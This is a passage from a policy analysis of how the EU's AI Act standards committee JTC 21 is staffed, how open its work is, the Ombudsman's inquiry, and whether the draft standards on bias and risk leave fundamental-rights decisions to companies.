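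Corporate Europe Observatory, the complainant, had proposed rules modelled on those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would bar AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of their knowledge. That is a fair objection to a ban on interested experts, but Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked that consultants disclose the clients they represent, which would not exclude anyone.

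The same preference for industry's knowledge and broad agreement explains why the Commission has not written common specifications. In February 2026 it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write them. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance would help companies understand their duties but carries no presumption of conformity.

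*Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), gives further reasons for caution. It points to an unresolved copyright problem and warns that extending such specifications to more EU laws before a general reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. These trade concerns carry weight when the aim is a uniform method of measurement, but less when the question is how much unequal treatment to allow. Even if experts agree on an answer to that question, they cannot accept it on behalf of the applicants, and the Commission's reluctance leaves the experts to answer it first.

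### Rights advice and public money

CEN and CENELEC responded to the complaint that they lack expertise by signing an agreement in January 2026 with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU body that provides research and advice on Charter rights. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA*, the agency will advise JTC 21 on fundamental rights and can take part in discussions and submit contributions. The agreement runs for an initial three years, with a review every year.

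The agency's advisory role gives the committee access to specialists who do not depend on industry, though the national standards bodies keep the votes. It began only when JTC 21 was four and a half years old and the draft on quality management had already been through its public enquiry.

The agency, CEN and CENELEC also hold three of the five permanent seats on the Act's advisory forum, which the Commission must consult before it adopts common specifications. To replace an inadequate standard with common specifications, the Commission would therefore have to consult a forum that includes the two organisations responsible for the standard.

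The European Commission helps fund the stakeholder organisations. On average, it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS, which represents environmental groups, €833,000, and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, has received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. Together, these grants total about €4.2 million, but they cover all fields of standardisation, not just AI. The Commission's own evaluation of the system, published in June 2025, found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with long procedures, the expense of taking part and fragmented participation at national level. EDRi had made much the same complaint in 2022.

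SBS, ETUC and ANEC have real influence in JTC 21. SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness with a co-chair from ANEC, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. EDRi's picture of a process dominated by large companies therefore needs some correction. But SBS speaks for businesses, including some that will have to comply with the Act. On the question of acceptable risk, these businesses may have more in common with a large provider than with a rejected job applicant.

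### The reform proposed in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. At a hearing in March, recorded in the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, had described the revision as a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic programme. The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), noted that the 2025 evaluation had drawn attention to the slow pace of standardisation.

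In a plan reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission promises clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. Unclear deadlines were hardly the problem for the AI Act, since CEN and CENELEC had exact dates and missed them. The plan keeps common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", in line with what the Commission had told the Ombudsman. It would also let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. This could shorten the wait for AI standards, but depending on how early a document qualifies, companies might rely on it before consumer and rights groups have finished contesting it.

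The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. Including the national bodies would partly answer one of EDRi's 2022 complaints. New repositories would give the public free access to standards made under EU law. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which lobbies for open-source software, welcomed the proposal and noted that it also provides for a Chief Standardisation Officer. In December, SBS, SMEunited and EBC supported the proposal's objectives in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but called for stronger representation of small firms.

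The announcement is about speed, competitiveness and Europe's influence abroad, and does not mention fundamental rights. Stéphane Séjourné, the executive vice-president who presented it, said that standards "may be technical, but they are also strategic", and that whoever sets them shapes future technologies and markets. This is hard to reconcile with the letter to the Ombudsman, in which the standards bodies only supply technical means for choices legislators have already made. If Séjourné is right, there is a case for deciding which subjects suit standards at all, as ANEC and BEUC have proposed. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal, so they could still write such a limit into the regulation.

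## What the record shows about membership, secrecy and content

EDRi's side and the Commission disagree about facts as well as principles, giving opposite accounts of whether industry dominates JTC 21 and how well outsiders can follow its work. Public summaries of the draft standards give some indication of how much the committee is deciding about rights.

### Two counts of the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of 143 people involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together the 55% that Euronews (2025) reported. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission relied on a questionnaire that JTC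 21's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and added a few names from other online sources. It could not confirm every name, and the Commission put the real number of experts at more than 200. The method may also overstate industry's share. The Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who declares membership online, but consultants and company staff often have a commercial reason to advertise such a role, while a civil servant has little to gain from it.

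The questionnaire drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, a rate of 75%, but ETUC cautioned that the sample might not be representative. The Commission left out this caution and presented a share of respondents as a share of all experts. "More than half" of the respondents, meaning at least 74 people, worked outside industry. If all 49 non-respondents worked in industry, those 74 would be only 38% of the eligible participants. If none of them did, the share from outside industry would be at least 63%. The quoted result therefore does not show whether most eligible participants worked in industry.

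The two headlines also conflict because the groupings differ. The Observatory's figures leave 29 people outside its four main groups, presumably including officials and staff of standards bodies. Adding them to the academics and civil society members gives 65 of 143, or 45%. The Observatory counts self-employed consultants with the consultancies, but they could have answered the questionnaire as independents. If seven of the 24 consultants did so, classifying them that way would give the Observatory's list a narrow majority outside industry too.

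Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so an "independent" consultant may be working for an AI company. Both headlines go further than the evidence, which shows that companies and consultancies provide roughly half of the experts and civil society provides few (9% in the Observatory's count). The large American companies Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the Observatory's list, whereas most of the European companies had one representative.

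### Influence beyond the head count

The committee's experts debate and draft the standards, but the national standards bodies vote on them. The few national committees that publish their membership appear more weighted towards industry than JTC 21 does in either count. In France, the Observatory found that industry held more than half the places and civil society 4%. In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. These figures support EDRi's 2022 complaint that civil society was weakest at national level.

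A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to the Observatory. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, so Microsoft does not gain three votes, but its staff have some control over how strongly to argue for that position. One expert told the Observatory that a delegate could support a proposal half-heartedly, or ask for clarification at just the right moment.

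The Observatory interviewed more than ten people, several of them anonymously. One interviewee recalled an apparent consensus among experts from seven countries, who all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for BEUC, said on the record that employees of one company, sitting in different national delegations, defended each other's comments. The Observatory is a campaigning organisation and selected these interviews, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, also acknowledged that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

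Most experts pay their own travel costs, and one from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. An officer on a national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. When so few people write, a well-prepared outsider can have a disproportionate effect. Civil society experts told the Observatory that they were improving the drafts.

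The argument over ISO's definition of risk partly supports them. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart said nobody had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it for use under the Act. The European draft on risk management now covers risks to fundamental rights, although the Act would have required this in any case.

### The fast track of October 2025

Some interviewees suspected large technology companies of slowing JTC 21 down to keep the work at international level. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, and ETUC noted that the draft on datasets needed more contributions.

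By then the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all the two organisations' standards, had intervened. On 30 September they postponed new AI projects that did not serve the Commission's request. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to have a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If a draft passed the enquiry and skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

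CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted the funded stakeholder organisations and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups still objected, and the chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns.

There are good grounds for concern because the measures reduced the role of the working groups, where civil society has most influence, in writing the delayed drafts. A small group of already active experts is also likely to favour people whose employers pay for their time. Leaving comments for a later version would let companies rely on a text with known faults, and the later correction would not help a job applicant whom a system had already wrongly rejected.

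However, the public enquiry remained a safeguard. National bodies used it to reject the draft of the quality-management standard, the only standard the Commission has cited so far, so CEN and CENELEC could not skip the vote on it.

The working group on risk management had also set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish the main standard sooner, and it planned to return to them in 2026. A catalogue could have given providers a common list of harms to check for. Without one, each provider has more freedom to choose which harms it checks for.

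### Who can see the work

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the participating bodies. The Observatory also quoted their code of conduct as committing participants to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full clause, which the Commission supplied to the Ombudsman, is narrower. It applies when participants use information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with prior consent. Even so, one expert from a non-profit believed the rules prohibited any discussion of who was on the committee.

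JTC 21 has a public website, and the inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. They pointed out that this was more than they usually did. Outsiders can learn from these sources which drafts exist and when to comment, but not who argued for a particular clause.

In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) said that data protection and copyright prevented wider release of the member list and minutes, and that anyone interested could apply to join through a national body. Joining would not have revealed who employed the experts because, as the Commission later explained, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them.

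In May 2025 the Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that its digital department did not hold these documents. Five officials in the AI Office unit that monitors JTC 21 can open the committee's folders on the platform, but EU access law covers documents that an institution holds, so the public has no right to request the papers in them from the Commission. The Observatory could have asked for a review of the refusal but did not. It had already complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July.

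In its complaint, the Observatory asked for consultants' clients to be disclosed. It also asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to improve the representation of societal interests. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked how many members represented industry, public authorities and civil society. The Commission answered that it held no official statistics, although its request for standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report on participation.

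Much of the legal argument concerned the scope of the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling on access to harmonised standards. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law, and so open to the public, only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On this reading, the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or expert contributions. The Commission concluded that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

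In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, Anjinho took a different view, noting that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission is probably right that the ruling does not oblige it to release them. But some other overriding public interest could still justify release, and the Commission gave little attention to whether the drafts' effect on fundamental rights might be one. Its commercial argument is also stronger for the text of a standard, which the standards bodies sell, than for a list of the people who wrote it.

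Under the Commission's reading of the ruling, the right to read a standard begins only when companies can already rely on it, which is too late for anyone who wants to influence the text. The public enquiry partly fills this gap, but it does not show which alternatives the committee rejected or whose employer proposed the version it kept.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho also found that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several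 ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later as a request for greater transparency.

The Commission can fairly point to the decision to counter the charge that it approves standards without examining them. It can also point to the cybersecurity draft. After officials reviewed that draft in late 2025 and listed the improvements it needed, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. When Anjinho decided the case, however, the Commission had not yet had to decide whether to cite a standard on bias.

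The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, and the Observatory's complaint was about openness and balance in their work. Anjinho therefore did not have to decide whether legislators should have left fundamental-rights questions to standards at all, which is EDRi's main objection. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. Parliament and the Council could go further, since, according to Adach, the regulation proposed in October includes new transparency requirements.

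### What the drafts do with rights

Harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights, as Gornet points out, so JTC 21 had no model to follow. If it capped the gap between two groups' selection rates, it would be deciding how much disparity is acceptable, which is what EDRi feared. If it only repeated the Act, authorities and courts would keep that decision, but companies would learn nothing about how to comply. The Commission's checklist also discourages drafters from repeating legal requirements inappropriately. JTC 21 could instead prescribe a procedure for finding and reducing harm without saying how much harm is too much.

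The summaries that ETUC published in February 2026 mostly describe procedures and measurements, and none mentions a limit on harm. The table's last column is an inference from those summaries, and the final texts may be more specific.

| Draft | What the summary describes | What the provider would apparently still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Methods for judging whether safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk, with attention to vulnerable people | How much risk to a right is acceptable |
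| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness | What result is good enough |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and models | Which differences between groups to treat as bias |
| Trustworthiness (prEN 18229) | Requirements and guidance on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | How accurate a system must be for its purpose |

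The trustworthiness drafts are meant for every sector, so they are unlikely to set a single accuracy threshold. A threshold suitable for a recruitment tool could be far too low for a system that helps control a power grid.

Galvagna observed in 2023 that EU policymakers appeared to be relying on standards for detailed guidance on protecting rights. Judging by the summaries, the drafts will set out what a provider should examine and record but give much less guidance on what result to achieve. Hallensleben told the Observatory that standards bodies' usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step against bias and still cause harm.

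Procedural rules can still protect people. A provider that has to measure selection rates creates evidence that an equality body or a court can later use. Without such a rule, a rejected applicant might never learn that selection rates differed between groups. This is close to the role EDRi accepted for standards in 2022.

The draft on bias is harder to reconcile with that limited role. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the draft's subject "includes" bias unwanted by the provider and deployer according to their specification of the system. By February, the summary described it as addressing bias they do not intend, in line with their specifications and within the framework of the Act. The later wording reads more like a limit on what the draft covers. EU equality law, by contrast, can prohibit a practice that disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to.

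The employer in the earlier example defines "qualified" by years in similar posts, from which other employers long excluded one group. If a recruitment system applies that rule perfectly, the provider could argue that it does what the specification intended, so the resulting gap between groups is not bias under the standard. Article 10 would still require the provider to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and the reference to the Act may bring such cases back into the standard. If it does not, companies will be able to narrow the meaning of bias through their own specifications.

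That would be a decision about equality, even though the standard contained no numerical threshold. It is the clearest support for EDRi's objection in the public summaries.

JTC 21 has also started work on a document about impact assessment and EU fundamental rights, which is not one of the ten subjects the Commission requested. If deployers use the document for their assessments under Article 27, the committee that writes the standards will also influence the safeguard that EDRi promoted to make up for the limits of standards.

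The draft on bias had not reached public enquiry by summer 2026. When it does, people outside the committee will be able to check whether its definition covers discrimination that results from a company's own specification.
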